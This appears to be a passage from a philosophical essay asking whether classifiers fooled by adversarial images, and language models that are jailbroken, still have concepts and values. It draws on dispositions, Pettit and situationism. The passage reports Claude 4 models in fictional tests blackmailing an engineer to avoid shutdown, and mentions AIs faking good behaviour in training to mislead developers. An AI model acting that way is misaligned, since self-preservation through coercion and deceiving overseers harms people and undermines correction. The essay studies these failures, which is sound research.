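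The example can be adapted to classifiers. Suppose two teams give the same labels to the same million photographs, but the first team goes by the animal and the second by a fine texture that it can see with an instrument. Training a network in the same way on either set of labels would produce identical networks. Both would label the altered panda "gibbon", which is wrong by the first team's standard and right by the second's. On Burge's approach, the first team's network could therefore have our concept of a panda and be mistaken about the image.

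But the patient has our concept because he uses the word as his doctor does and accepts correction. A trained classifier does not defer to anyone. Engineers can retrain it, but then it is the engineers who care about using "panda" correctly. The patient also has one false belief among many true ones, whereas an ordinary classifier misclassifies some slightly altered version of almost every photograph. Burge's case shows that a person can have a concept and make a stubborn error about it. It supports step 3 only if learning from people's labels can replace the patient's willingness to be corrected.

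### A packed glass is still fragile

Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would survive being struck, yet it seems as fragile as before. It is therefore a counterexample to a simple definition on which an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the packing a masker because it blocks the disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A perturbation might similarly mask a classifier's ability to recognise pandas.

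If we call every perturbation a mask, however, we can excuse every error, because any failure disappears when we replace the picture with one that the classifier gets right. Philosophers face the same problem when they define fragility as breaking when struck "under standard conditions". Unless they can say what those conditions are, they can dismiss any case in which the glass doesn't break by calling the conditions nonstandard. We can identify packing as a mask without relying on whether the glass breaks, because we know that packing absorbs the blow. To call a perturbation a mask, we would need to know how it interferes with a process that normally leads from the panda to the label.

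An object can also appear to have a disposition it lacks. Suppose a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart when he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it does not seem fragile. Likewise, a classifier that identifies cats by the sofas they usually sit on could give the right answers without being able to recognise cats. If a classifier is right on ordinary photographs and wrong under attack, the attack may be masking a real ability, or the ordinary photographs may be making it appear to have an ability it lacks.

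David Manley and Ryan Wasserman discuss a case closer to adversarial images in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). A sturdy concrete block withstands heavy blows but has one weak spot, and it would break if it landed on that spot in a particular way. The block is still not fragile. They propose that an object has a disposition if it would show the relevant behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases. By this standard, a classifier is disposed to label pandas correctly, because nearly all small changes to the image leave its answer the same.

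The standard needs a way to weigh the cases, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone has a workable one. Weak spots become the usual case when an attacker searches for them. A classifier also has weak spots near most photographs, unlike the block, which has only a single one.

Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but deny that it is disposed to break when struck. Similarly, a classifier might be able to recognise pandas in pictures that nobody has attacked, but most people mean more than that by having the concept. Choi also argues that an object is not fragile if its own structure would stop it from breaking, although others disagree. This matters for classifiers because an attack exploits a weakness in the network's own parameters, whereas the packing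 is outside the glass.

### Knowing and showing it

Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics to the same problem. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which shows they know that unsupported things fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, because their hands are clumsy.

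A failure can also persist under a fairer test, which makes it better evidence of a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, and he still did not master its grammar.

Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fair by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or choosing tasks that suit each. For example, one study found that people's recognition collapses when a small patch of a photograph shrinks below a certain size, while networks get worse only gradually, but the researchers had selected the patches for people. When other researchers selected patches for networks, the networks' recognition collapsed suddenly too.

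A second case concerns pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which people classify as a cat and many networks classify as an elephant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the class, and these networks then classified by shape. Firestone takes this to show that such networks can use shape but that ordinary training does not require it. This is a fair point about what this type of network can learn, but the experiment does not show that the original networks had a shape-based concept of a cat and failed to express it, because the researchers had to change the training to produce networks that used shape.

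Firestone's example of a real deficit is the failure of networks to tell whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance at this task. On one such problem, the best network learned nothing useful from a million examples, while people needed six to learn it. Human eyesight, a restricted choice of labels and a task designed for people cannot explain this difference.

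Adversarial images fall between these cases. Unequal conditions explain only part of the difference between people and networks, since a large gap remained when Veerabadran and colleagues gave both the same two options. Competence is also harder to separate from performance in a classifier than in a baby, whose knowledge of gravity does not depend on its hands. A classifier uses the same parameters to store whatever it has learned and to produce its answer, so anyone who credits it with hidden competence has to say where in the network that competence is. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply Firestone's distinction to language models, where this problem also arises.

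### Lens flares and other artefacts

Buckner thinks that the debate about non-robust features has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. A pattern can also be an artefact, which the processing adds but which may still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but nothing in the scene has its shape. Similarly, when a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot helps to locate the jump but gives the wrong height there. Buckner also once had a cycling route on which flickering sunlight in a certain forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer across his vision. He could tell from the aura where he was, although it was not a feature of the forest.

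Buckner considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the late stages of a network produce artefacts like these, but he does not conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds see colours that people cannot, and their plumage really has those colours. A pattern that only a network detects could be just as real. What counts as an artefact also depends on purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

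Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a pattern is an artefact. Researchers can trace the pattern to the design choice that causes it, as they did with the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images. They can also check whether very different learning methods find the same pattern. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features transferred poorly between learning methods, which is some evidence that those features are artefacts. Finally, researchers can change the pattern and see whether something in the world changes too. If it does, the pattern is probably not an artefact. Medicine that stops the aura leaves the forest unchanged, which shows that the aura was not part of the forest.

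If a classifier's wrong answers come from artefacts, it might have roughly the right concept but process some pictures badly. A person who mistakes a lens flare for a laser beam still knows what a laser beam is. This defence is weaker if the artefacts also produce many of the right answers, since someone who recognises a forest only by an aura does not know what a forest looks like.

Buckner adds that there is usually no true answer about what an adversarial image shows. This is plausible for patterns that a program generates from scratch, but less so for the altered panda, because the original photograph was of a panda and people still see one.

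### Why rare errors can be close to everything

A classifier that is rarely wrong can still have errors near almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) explained how this happens in an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network must classify the point by which sphere it is on.

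"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

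They then proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

d = Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The errors are farthest from a typical point when they all lie in one cap around a pole. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so nearly all of the surface is close to the equator.

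For an error rate of 1%, p is 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the edge of the cap is 2.326 × 0.045 = 0.104 above the equator. A typical point is therefore about a tenth of the radius from an error. Gilmer and colleagues measured the distances from a million random points to actual caps, and the formula fitted closely. On a circle (n = 2), a single arc of errors covering 1% of the circle would be about 1.25 times the radius away on average.

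Greater accuracy increases the distance only slowly. With one error in 10 million points, the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles it. A distance of 0.3, the gap between the spheres, would require about one error in 100 billion points.

On the spheres, then, a system can have no errors near most points only if its error rate is extremely low, whatever concept it has. People who have the concept of a cat sometimes mistake a cat for something else, and we do not expect them to be nearly infallible. If cats and dogs were spheres in 500 dimensions, then once we knew a classifier's error rate, we would learn nothing more about its concept from the mere presence of nearby errors.

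The same work also contains evidence for critics of step 3. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that answers "inner sphere" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and the network learns the α's. The network classifies every point correctly only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet at least 325 of the 500 α's were outside this range.

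The classifier can be so accurate because errors in the α's cancel. Suppose half of them are 0.3 and half are 1.3, so that all 500 are wrong. At a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate averages 1/500, so the weighted sum is close to the average α, 0.8. Fewer than one point in a hundred million gets the wrong label. But moving a typical point by about 0.21, increasing the size of the coordinates with the larger α's and shrinking the others, raises the sum above 1, and the classifier mislabels it.

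Gilmer and colleagues say such a network is "misunderstanding" the task. They calculate that in 2,000 dimensions a similar network could ignore 62% of the input and still make only about one error in 10¹⁴ points. In another experiment, they started with a perfect network and trained it further to reduce its average loss. After 1,000 steps, they could find adversarial errors. Davis remarks that a person would not need a million points to notice that they all lie at one of two distances from the centre.

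The simpler network did learn a correct rule when it had 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to get a robust classifier for the spheres, based on the fact that two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart. So errors near most points are unavoidable only for a classifier that makes some errors.

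Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, which limits how far the result applies to them. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but only for classes that take up enough of the space. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that contained 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from an image. An ordinary network got 0.7% of images wrong, and its nearest errors were on average only 1.3 away. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 1.4% wrong, with the nearest errors about 5.0 away on average. That distance is probably an overestimate, because a search can miss the nearest error.

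The robust network therefore made twice as many errors, but they were almost four times as far away. On digits, geometry does not force errors to be as close as the ordinary network's were, so their closeness is some evidence of what that network had learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

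### Telling a masked concept from a different one

A classifier can give the same wrong answer to an adversarial image either because it has the concept but something masks it, or because it has a different concept. We can't determine which explanation is right by collecting more errors of this kind, but we could with other observations.

Researchers could examine the network's middle layers as it labels the altered panda. If those layers still represent the panda's shape and the perturbation merely outweighs it in the final step, a new final step trained on ordinary photographs might recover the right label. This would show where the network's competence lies and how the perturbation hides it. To confirm this, researchers would also have to attack the repaired network, since it might only have escaped an attack designed for the old final step. If the middle layers contain little trace of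 the shape, the network had little competence for the perturbation to hide.

Researchers could also remove a suspect pattern from ordinary photographs. A classifier that relies on the pattern should then do much worse, while one that sorts by the animal should do nearly as well as before. The cat with an elephant's skin is a rough version of this test, and the answer "elephant" suggests that many ordinary networks have a concept in which texture counts for more than it does in ours. Clear pictures that weren't made to fool the classifier are also useful, because a mask should make no difference to them. If the classifier often disagrees with people about these pictures, that would suggest it has a different concept, as it does for the robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested.

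Correction may be the most informative test, because it was decisive in Burge's example. After one sentence from his doctor, the patient would not have claimed to have arthritis in his upper arm either. If a few corrected pictures made a classifier withstand quite different kinds of attack, it would probably have had the right criterion already and needed only to rely on it. So far, correction has taken far more than a few pictures. The record-holding robust network for CIFAR-10 trained on 500 million, and Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks still make errors just beyond the distance they trained for.

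## Does the same hold for caring about a value?

Step 5 of the argument from image classifiers moves from concepts to values. If a classifier can have the concept of a cat and still fail under attack, then an agent can supposedly care about honesty and still lie when someone words a prompt cleverly enough. This step needs separate support because an agent can understand a value perfectly without caring about it, as a con artist understands honesty. Even if fooled classifiers do have their concepts, that would show only that a manipulated agent may still know what honesty is.

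### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith gives the fullest comparison between classifying cats and acting on a value in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which would lead to good behaviour in training and to catastrophe once the AIs were powerful. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but he doubts that strangeness alone leads to catastrophe.

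He compares two tasks. In one, an AI must find all the cat pictures in a set and choose one. In the other, it must find all the actions in a set that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and choose one. Adversarial images can fool current cat classifiers, but he believes these classifiers are still reliable enough on real photographs, even of kinds they never trained on. He sees no difference in principle between the tasks, so an AI might reliably choose suitable actions even if its idea of following instructions differed somewhat from ours. He says he is not an expert on the evidence about classifiers, and suggests testing the comparison by training AIs on one range of options and examining their choices on another.

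He also imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One is motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The second AI may still act honestly wherever it matters, since the two concepts may also match in the new situations it actually meets. People's concepts of honesty differ in this way too. Bob and Sally both care a great deal about honesty and agree about nearly all everyday cases, but disagree about some bizarre ones. If we trust Sally in an unusual situation, this difference makes us a little less sure of Bob, but it doesn't lead us to expect him to lie.

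Carlsmith is arguing about safety, which requires less than caring. An AI that acts on schmonesty could be safe even if it did not care about honesty at all. His argument extends to caring only if acting on a close variant of a value counts as caring about that value. The example of Bob and Sally makes this plausible, since nobody would say that at most one of them cares about honesty. But schmonesty might also be something like "saying what a fact-checker would accept", which matches honesty wherever anyone is likely to check. An AI with that motive does not care about honesty, even if it rarely acts differently from an AI that does.

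We would also have to add that the AI's good behaviour comes from the value. Carlsmith sets aside AIs that behave well in training only to mislead their developers, although he worries about them a great deal. He notes that nobody has this worry about an image classifier. He also says that an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier.

Carlsmith complains that people often count an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence and ignore its good behaviour there. His complaint applies directly to the jailbreaking essay, which infers from language models' failures that they have not internalised the rule against helping people do serious harm. If a model's harmful answers to oddly worded requests are evidence about its values, so are its refusals of other oddly worded requests.

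### A value with parts missing

How much the failures should count depends on what a value is. On an account that an AI researcher published in 2022, valuing something means having influences on one's decisions that favour it in a range of contexts. Valuing candy might consist of thousands of small influences that a lifetime of rewards has built up. One makes the person reach for candy when they see it, another makes getting candy a goal when they are hungry and could easily get some, and another makes them salivate when they hear the word "candy".

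The person would still value candy if someone removed the influence on salivation, and probably also if many of the influences became weaker or responded to slightly different triggers. But if every influence responded to flowers instead of candy, the person would have an odd habit of eating flowers and would no longer value candy. Two people can also share a value in different forms. For example, two students may both care about school, though one cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a good physics book.

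On this account, caring comes in degrees, and a gap in it need not matter much. That suits the argument from image classifiers, but it makes caring very easy to achieve. A model that refused harmful requests only in familiar wordings would also have a value of sorts, though a narrow one. On the jailbreaking essay's view, the model would have only a narrow substitute for the value. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how many contexts an influence must reach before we say that the agent cares.

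The same researcher expects agents that can think about their own thinking to protect their values. Suppose an agent wants to make diamonds, and a certain line of thought would trick it into adopting a useless plan. If it foresees this, it also foresees making fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to start down that line of thought. A human example is a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will keep away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency.

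The man's response to his weakness is better evidence of whether he cares about his wife than the weakness itself. If he kept booking the same house, we would doubt that he cared about her. But an agent can avoid only the dangers that it recognises and has some control over. A chatbot's users choose what it reads, so it cannot avoid manipulative prompts. At best it can notice that a prompt is manipulative and respond accordingly.

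### Can someone fool a person's values?

People who plainly care about something can act against it. A devoted father might give his child poison because someone had swapped the labels on two bottles, or fail to respond to the child's cries because someone had drugged him. Nobody would conclude that he did not love the child. The case is less clear if a cult persuaded him to abandon the child, because the cult may have ended his love instead of misdirecting it.

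In a 2018 online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant argued that human values also have adversarial inputs. Evolution shaped the brain with little foresight, and parts of it resemble trained networks, so we should expect it to have similar faults. The participant suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and listed cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism among the examples of bad judgement outside it. Ineffective charities might also succeed by exploiting whatever part of the brain estimates how much our actions help others.

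Another participant asked what would count as an error here. A classifier is wrong when its label conflicts with human judgement or with what the picture shows. A person's values are the standard for what that person should want, so it is unclear what they could conflict with. This participant expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, not to rank them at random. If an argument then persuaded someone to prefer one of them, it would probably have changed their beliefs, not their values.

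The first participant replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood in familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A third participant described human failures as behaviour that is bad by the standard of what we would endorse under ideal conditions. This standard lets us say that a manipulated person has made an error if they would reject the outcome after thinking it over freely. It may not help with the most thorough manipulation, which could also change what the person would accept on reflection.

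Another objection was that people can reason explicitly about their values and may notice when something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training photographs. The first participant agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both can err in the same direction, as when people believe what suits them, and a manipulator much more capable than any human might fool both.

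The examples from history show that manipulation can lead caring people to do terrible things, but not that human values fail near almost every ordinary situation, the way an ordinary classifier fails near almost every photograph. A cult usually works on a person for a long time, and we know of no change as slight as one step in each pixel value that would turn most loving parents against their children. But nobody has been able to search a person's possible experiences the way an attacker searches images, so the worst case for human values is unknown, as it is for human vision.

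### What love and respect require

In *Restating the claims* (2018), a reply to critics of his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some kinds of caring require good conduct even in far-fetched situations. Loving someone requires giving them care, being honest with them requires telling them the truth, and respecting them requires leaving them room to act as they choose. Each also requires being disposed to do the same if circumstances were different. For example, you do not love your partner if your care would end as soon as they lost their job.

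Pettit counts very unlikely circumstances as heavily as likely ones. In an Oscar Wilde comedy, Jack has reason to worry about a woman who is set on marrying a man with a different name. Real love would survive the discovery of a name one disliked, however improbable that discovery was. Write S for the set of situations that count, P(s) for the probability of each, and c(s) for whether you would give care in it (1 if you would, 0 if not). The probability that you will give care is

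Σ P(s) · c(s), summed over all s in S

Pettit's condition is instead

c(s) = 1 for every s in S

If you would abandon your partner only in a situation with a one-in-a-million chance of arising, the sum falls by just a millionth, but you do not meet Pettit's condition. The sum resembles average-case accuracy, and the condition is a form of worst-case robustness.

He sets the stricter condition because love and respect protect us against other people's wills. We want good odds against natural threats, which is why we are happy to be vaccinated. But we want security against people who could decide to harm us, so we value the law's protection even among those who wish us well. Someone who loves you does not work out on each occasion whether they would gain by letting you down.

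The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson objects that people can drop their dispositions, so a loving disposition leaves you vulnerable to a change of heart. He thinks we value robust care because it gives us more care overall. Pettit answers that a disposition can increase our security without lasting forever or protecting us absolutely. In his book he had said that such a disposition must "constitute or at least approximate" a guarantee. "Approximate" allows some failures, but Pettit does not say how many, so we cannot tell from his view exactly when a lapse rules out love.

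Much also depends on which situations belong to S. Pettit leaves out those in which nothing calls for care, or in which something else matters more. A friend who usually brings you soup when you are ill may instead go to hospital for an emergency of their own. He also leaves out situations in which something prevents you from acting on your disposition, or in which people would normally excuse you. The cases of the father with the swapped bottles and the father under the influence of a drug would presumably fall outside S. A bribe would not, since people do not normally accept it as an excuse. Someone who would lie if a stranger offered enough money is not honest, even if no such stranger ever appears.

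A language model that cares in Pettit's sense would therefore have to withstand every temptation in S, including those a skilled adversary designs, but not prompts that deprive it of the ability to act on its values. People have had centuries to agree on what excuses a person, but there are no settled excuses for language models. A defender could say that any successful prompt must have blocked the model's ability, which is as unhelpful as calling every perturbation a mask. To decide whether a prompt falls outside S, we need to know what it does to the model, beyond the fact that it worked.

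### A dime in a phone booth

Psychologists have tested how consistently people behave when circumstances change in ordinary ways. Their results led some philosophers to situationism. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, describes situationists as holding that behaviour comes from narrow traits that apply only in particular circumstances, such as sailing in rough weather, rather than from broad traits such as courage or fairness.

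The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the experiments that the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris relied on. In one, 88% of people who had just found a dime left by researchers in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't found a dime. In another, participants heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. When they were alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% did when a stranger beside them ignored the noise. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, an authority figure told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65% went up to a level they believed could kill.

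Harman and Doris objected that trivial things determine whether people help, not just that people sometimes behave badly. A compassionate person should respond to another person's need, and finding a dime has no bearing on that need. They concluded that most people lack compassion as a broad trait, though Doris allowed that a few may have it.

The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. Other researchers had trouble replicating the dime result, although many experiments on mood and helping found a similar pattern. Laboratory emergencies may also be misleading. In 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in three countries, at least one bystander intervened 90.9% of the time. But on average, only 3.8 of the roughly 16 people present intervened, so most bystanders did not.

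Philosophers have offered other explanations. The participants who ignored the screams may have been compassionate but afraid of embarrassing themselves. Defenders of Aristotle reply that he considered virtue rare, so we should expect most people to lack it. According to the psychologist Walter Mischel, someone whose behavior changes from one situation to the next can still have a stable personality if the changes follow a consistent pattern. For example, at a summer camp one child reliably responded to teasing with insults while another did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "mixed" traits, which contain both good and bad dispositions and so are neither virtues nor vices.

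The situationists' standard covers a much smaller range of situations than Pettit's. They ask for steady conduct across situations that people commonly meet, and nobody searches for the one in which a particular person will fail. A failure is more telling as a result, because if one passive stranger's presence stops someone from helping, the same could happen on any street, whereas a manipulation that took an expert months to design may never happen to anyone else. Still, it would be harsh to conclude that the participants did not care about other people at all. Compassion as a virtue demands more than caring does, and many of them might have helped under slightly different conditions.

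Some researchers already apply a similar standard to language models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that if a model's character is more than superficial role-play, it consists in stable values across situations and over time. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) gives the example of an institution that acquires an AI agent advertised as "utilitarian", which should then be reliably utilitarian in a wide range of situations. Neither paper requires the model to withstand every attack.

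Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a version of the situationist experiments on four models. They took moral questions and put a short story in front of each, which was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had nothing to do with the question. One unpleasant story described a foul smell. Some of the questions had a clearly better answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. For these they measured

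p(follows the rule) / [ p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule) ]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each of the two actions. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant stories lowered this measure by more than 30% on average. But every kind of story lowered it in this model, including pleasant ones, so the drop can't all be attributed to unpleasantness. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the measure by a little over 10% on average in the most affected model.

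GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, was steadier. The stories had no reliable effect on how it judged other people's conduct. The other three were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and none of the four is recent, so we can infer little from the experiment about the best models of late 2026. But it does show a kind of instability that occurs without an attacker. We would have more reason to doubt the values of a model with a lot of this instability than those of a model that failed only under a contrived prompt.

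### Teaching the action or the reason

AI developers need to know whether good behaviour in one kind of situation will carry over to others. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes acted seriously unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the models acted on their own and used software tools.

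The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and did nothing unethical. This reduced its rate of bad choices only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, produced the same improvement. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, so the AI never had to resist a temptation of its own. As the last step in preparing the examples, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, almost as bad as before training. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour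 than models trained on the dilemmas themselves.

These experiments help to distinguish a value from a narrow substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, almost never chose blackmail after practising on similar dilemmas. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never practised on such dilemmas. On blackmail alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good. The researchers could tell them apart by testing a wide range of situations, without finding the worst input for either.

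Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the models learned the reasons behind the rule and so came to care about it. They do not fully understand why their methods work, and variety in the training data seems to help on its own. For example, when they added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though it did not need the tools. They also concede that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. All of this research was done by a company on its own models.

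Two other findings suggest that the values may not have been fully the model's own. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical course more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also still gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that good behaviour does not by itself show that a system has learned the underlying values. It draws on Aristotle's account of virtue, in which being virtuous means using practical wisdom to respond well as circumstances change.

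### Deceiving an agent and changing what moves it

When someone swaps the labels on the bottles, the father's love still guides him, and he fails only because he has the facts wrong. When a cult turns him against his child, he may know all the relevant facts and act on a different motive. An agent can also keep a value but act on a stronger motive. Carlsmith describes an AI that has some motivation not to lie but decides that lying is worth it when the stakes are high enough. This AI cares about honesty, but too little to keep it from lying in those cases.

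An image classifier has no goals, so an adversarial image can only make it misclassify. In this respect, the panda that a network labels "gibbon" is like the bottle with the wrong label. The comparison with classifiers therefore supports step 5 only for agents that misjudge their situation, not for those that judge it correctly and do the wrong thing anyway.

The blackmail tests seem to belong to the second group. According to Kutasov and colleagues, models that chose blackmail often wrote beforehand that their plan could count as blackmail. One called its plan an ethical grey area and went ahead because shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal. It understood what it was about to do to the fictional engineer. But the researchers also think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories about AI usually go. If so, the model was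 more like an actor playing a villain than someone who had weighed real harm and accepted it. The tendency would still be worrying, because a real situation can also look like the opening of a story.

Step 6 treats a model's bad behaviour under a contrived prompt as the same kind of failure as a classifier's error on an adversarial image. That claim needs checking case by case. A model that believes a false claim about who is asking, or why, may care about the value but apply it to the wrong facts. If a model recognises the harm but helps because the request has an unusual form, it has a different fault, which classifiers do not share.

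### Guarding against lapses

Caring also involves an attitude to one's own motives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes caring from desiring, as DRMacIver (2025) explains in an online notebook. A bored person may want to watch a film without caring about it, while a burnt-out person may care about their work without wanting to do it. For Frankfurt, part of caring about something is thinking it important to desire it. He also describes a mother who is tempted to abandon her child but finds she cannot, because she would be betraying what she cares about most.

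On this view, we should expect someone who cares to take precautions against losing the motive, like the man who avoids the holiday home. We should also expect them to regret it when they fail, like a person who apologises and tries to repair the damage. These responses can be good evidence of caring even after a serious lapse. A classifier has no such responses, so when it fails under attack, we lack much of the evidence we would use to judge whether a person cared.

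It is harder to tell whether a language model cares about a value. A model can apologise and explain what it did wrong, but training can produce an apology as easily as a refusal, so the words alone are weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a model learning of a weakness in itself and guarding against it, even though this set back its current task and it had not been trained to take that particular step. This would be evidence of caring even if the model could not withstand every attack.

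Developers can add a separate program that screens prompts and blocks harmful answers, but this does not make the model care about a value, just as locking the till does not make a cashier more honest. Carlsmith distinguishes restricting what an AI can do from shaping what it is motivated to do, and he counts both towards safety. Only the motivation bears on caring, so researchers who want to learn about the model's values have to test it without the filter.

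A gambler who asks a casino to ban them also relies on a barrier that other people enforce, but the request is evidence that the gambler cares about stopping.

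## When must a value or concept withstand a worst-case search?

Whether an AI system cares about a value and whether it is safe to rely on are separate questions, although people tend to answer both with the same evidence. A surgeon can care deeply about patients and still have hands too unsteady to operate safely, and a lift brake keeps passengers safe without caring about them.

Suppose a chatbot gives one seriously harmful answer per million conversations. If a person lapsed that rarely, we would hardly doubt that they cared. But over a billion conversations, the chatbot would give about a thousand harmful answers. Its developers could accept a thousand rude remarks, but not a thousand answers that might each help someone start an epidemic. The safety standard depends on how many chances the chatbot has to fail and how much harm each failure does, and neither is evidence of the chatbot's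 motives.

Carlsmith judges an AI's safety by how it behaves on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real opportunity to go rogue, for example by seizing power or preventing its own shutdown. On these inputs, the AI must either follow its instructions or fail in some way short of catastrophe. Bad behaviour on inputs that never come up does not count against it, so developers can help it meet the standard by giving it fewer dangerous opportunities.

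How hard this standard is to meet depends on where the inputs come from. A fault that affects one input in a million stays rare if nobody picks inputs for their power to cause failure, but it may turn up every time if an attacker or the AI's own planning picks them.

### Recognising a cat and making the most cat-like picture

Carlsmith contrasts asking a system to classify an unfamiliar kind of cat picture with asking it to create the most cat-like picture possible. He expects the second task to require a much closer match to our concept of a cat.

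Write C(x) for the system's cat score for picture x. To classify, the system takes whatever picture arrives and checks whether C(x) is above some threshold. If C is wrong about a few odd pictures, that matters only when one of them happens to arrive. To create the most cat-like picture, the system has to find

x* = the picture x with the highest C(x)

Now every possible picture is a candidate. If C is far too high for even one picture that shows no cat, the search may well return that picture, however accurate C is on photographs.

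It is not obvious how to find a system's most cat-like picture. An image generator asked for one produces a reasonable cat, but following the gradient of a classifier's score may produce something very different. Carlsmith leans towards the gradient test, because asking people what would taste best to them would not necessarily give the right answer either. Similar searches by Salvatore and colleagues mostly ended in pictures that looked like noise, and nobody knows what the same search would find in a person.

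### How a wide search finds rare errors

Suppose an AI plans by drawing options at random and picking the one with the highest score. Nearly all options have a quality spread evenly between 0 and 10, and for these the score equals the quality. One option in a million is a disaster with a quality of −100 but a score of 11. Engineers who test the score on 10,000 random options have a 99% chance of finding no errors.

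If the AI considers n options, the chance that they include at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

A disaster always wins if it is among them, because no ordinary option scores above 10.

| Options considered | Chance of picking a disaster | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −59.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | −100.0 |

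Considering a thousand options instead of ten improves the result. Searching beyond a thousand turns up almost no better ordinary options and mainly makes a disaster more likely. A search that follows a gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do, can reach a disastrous option in far fewer steps.

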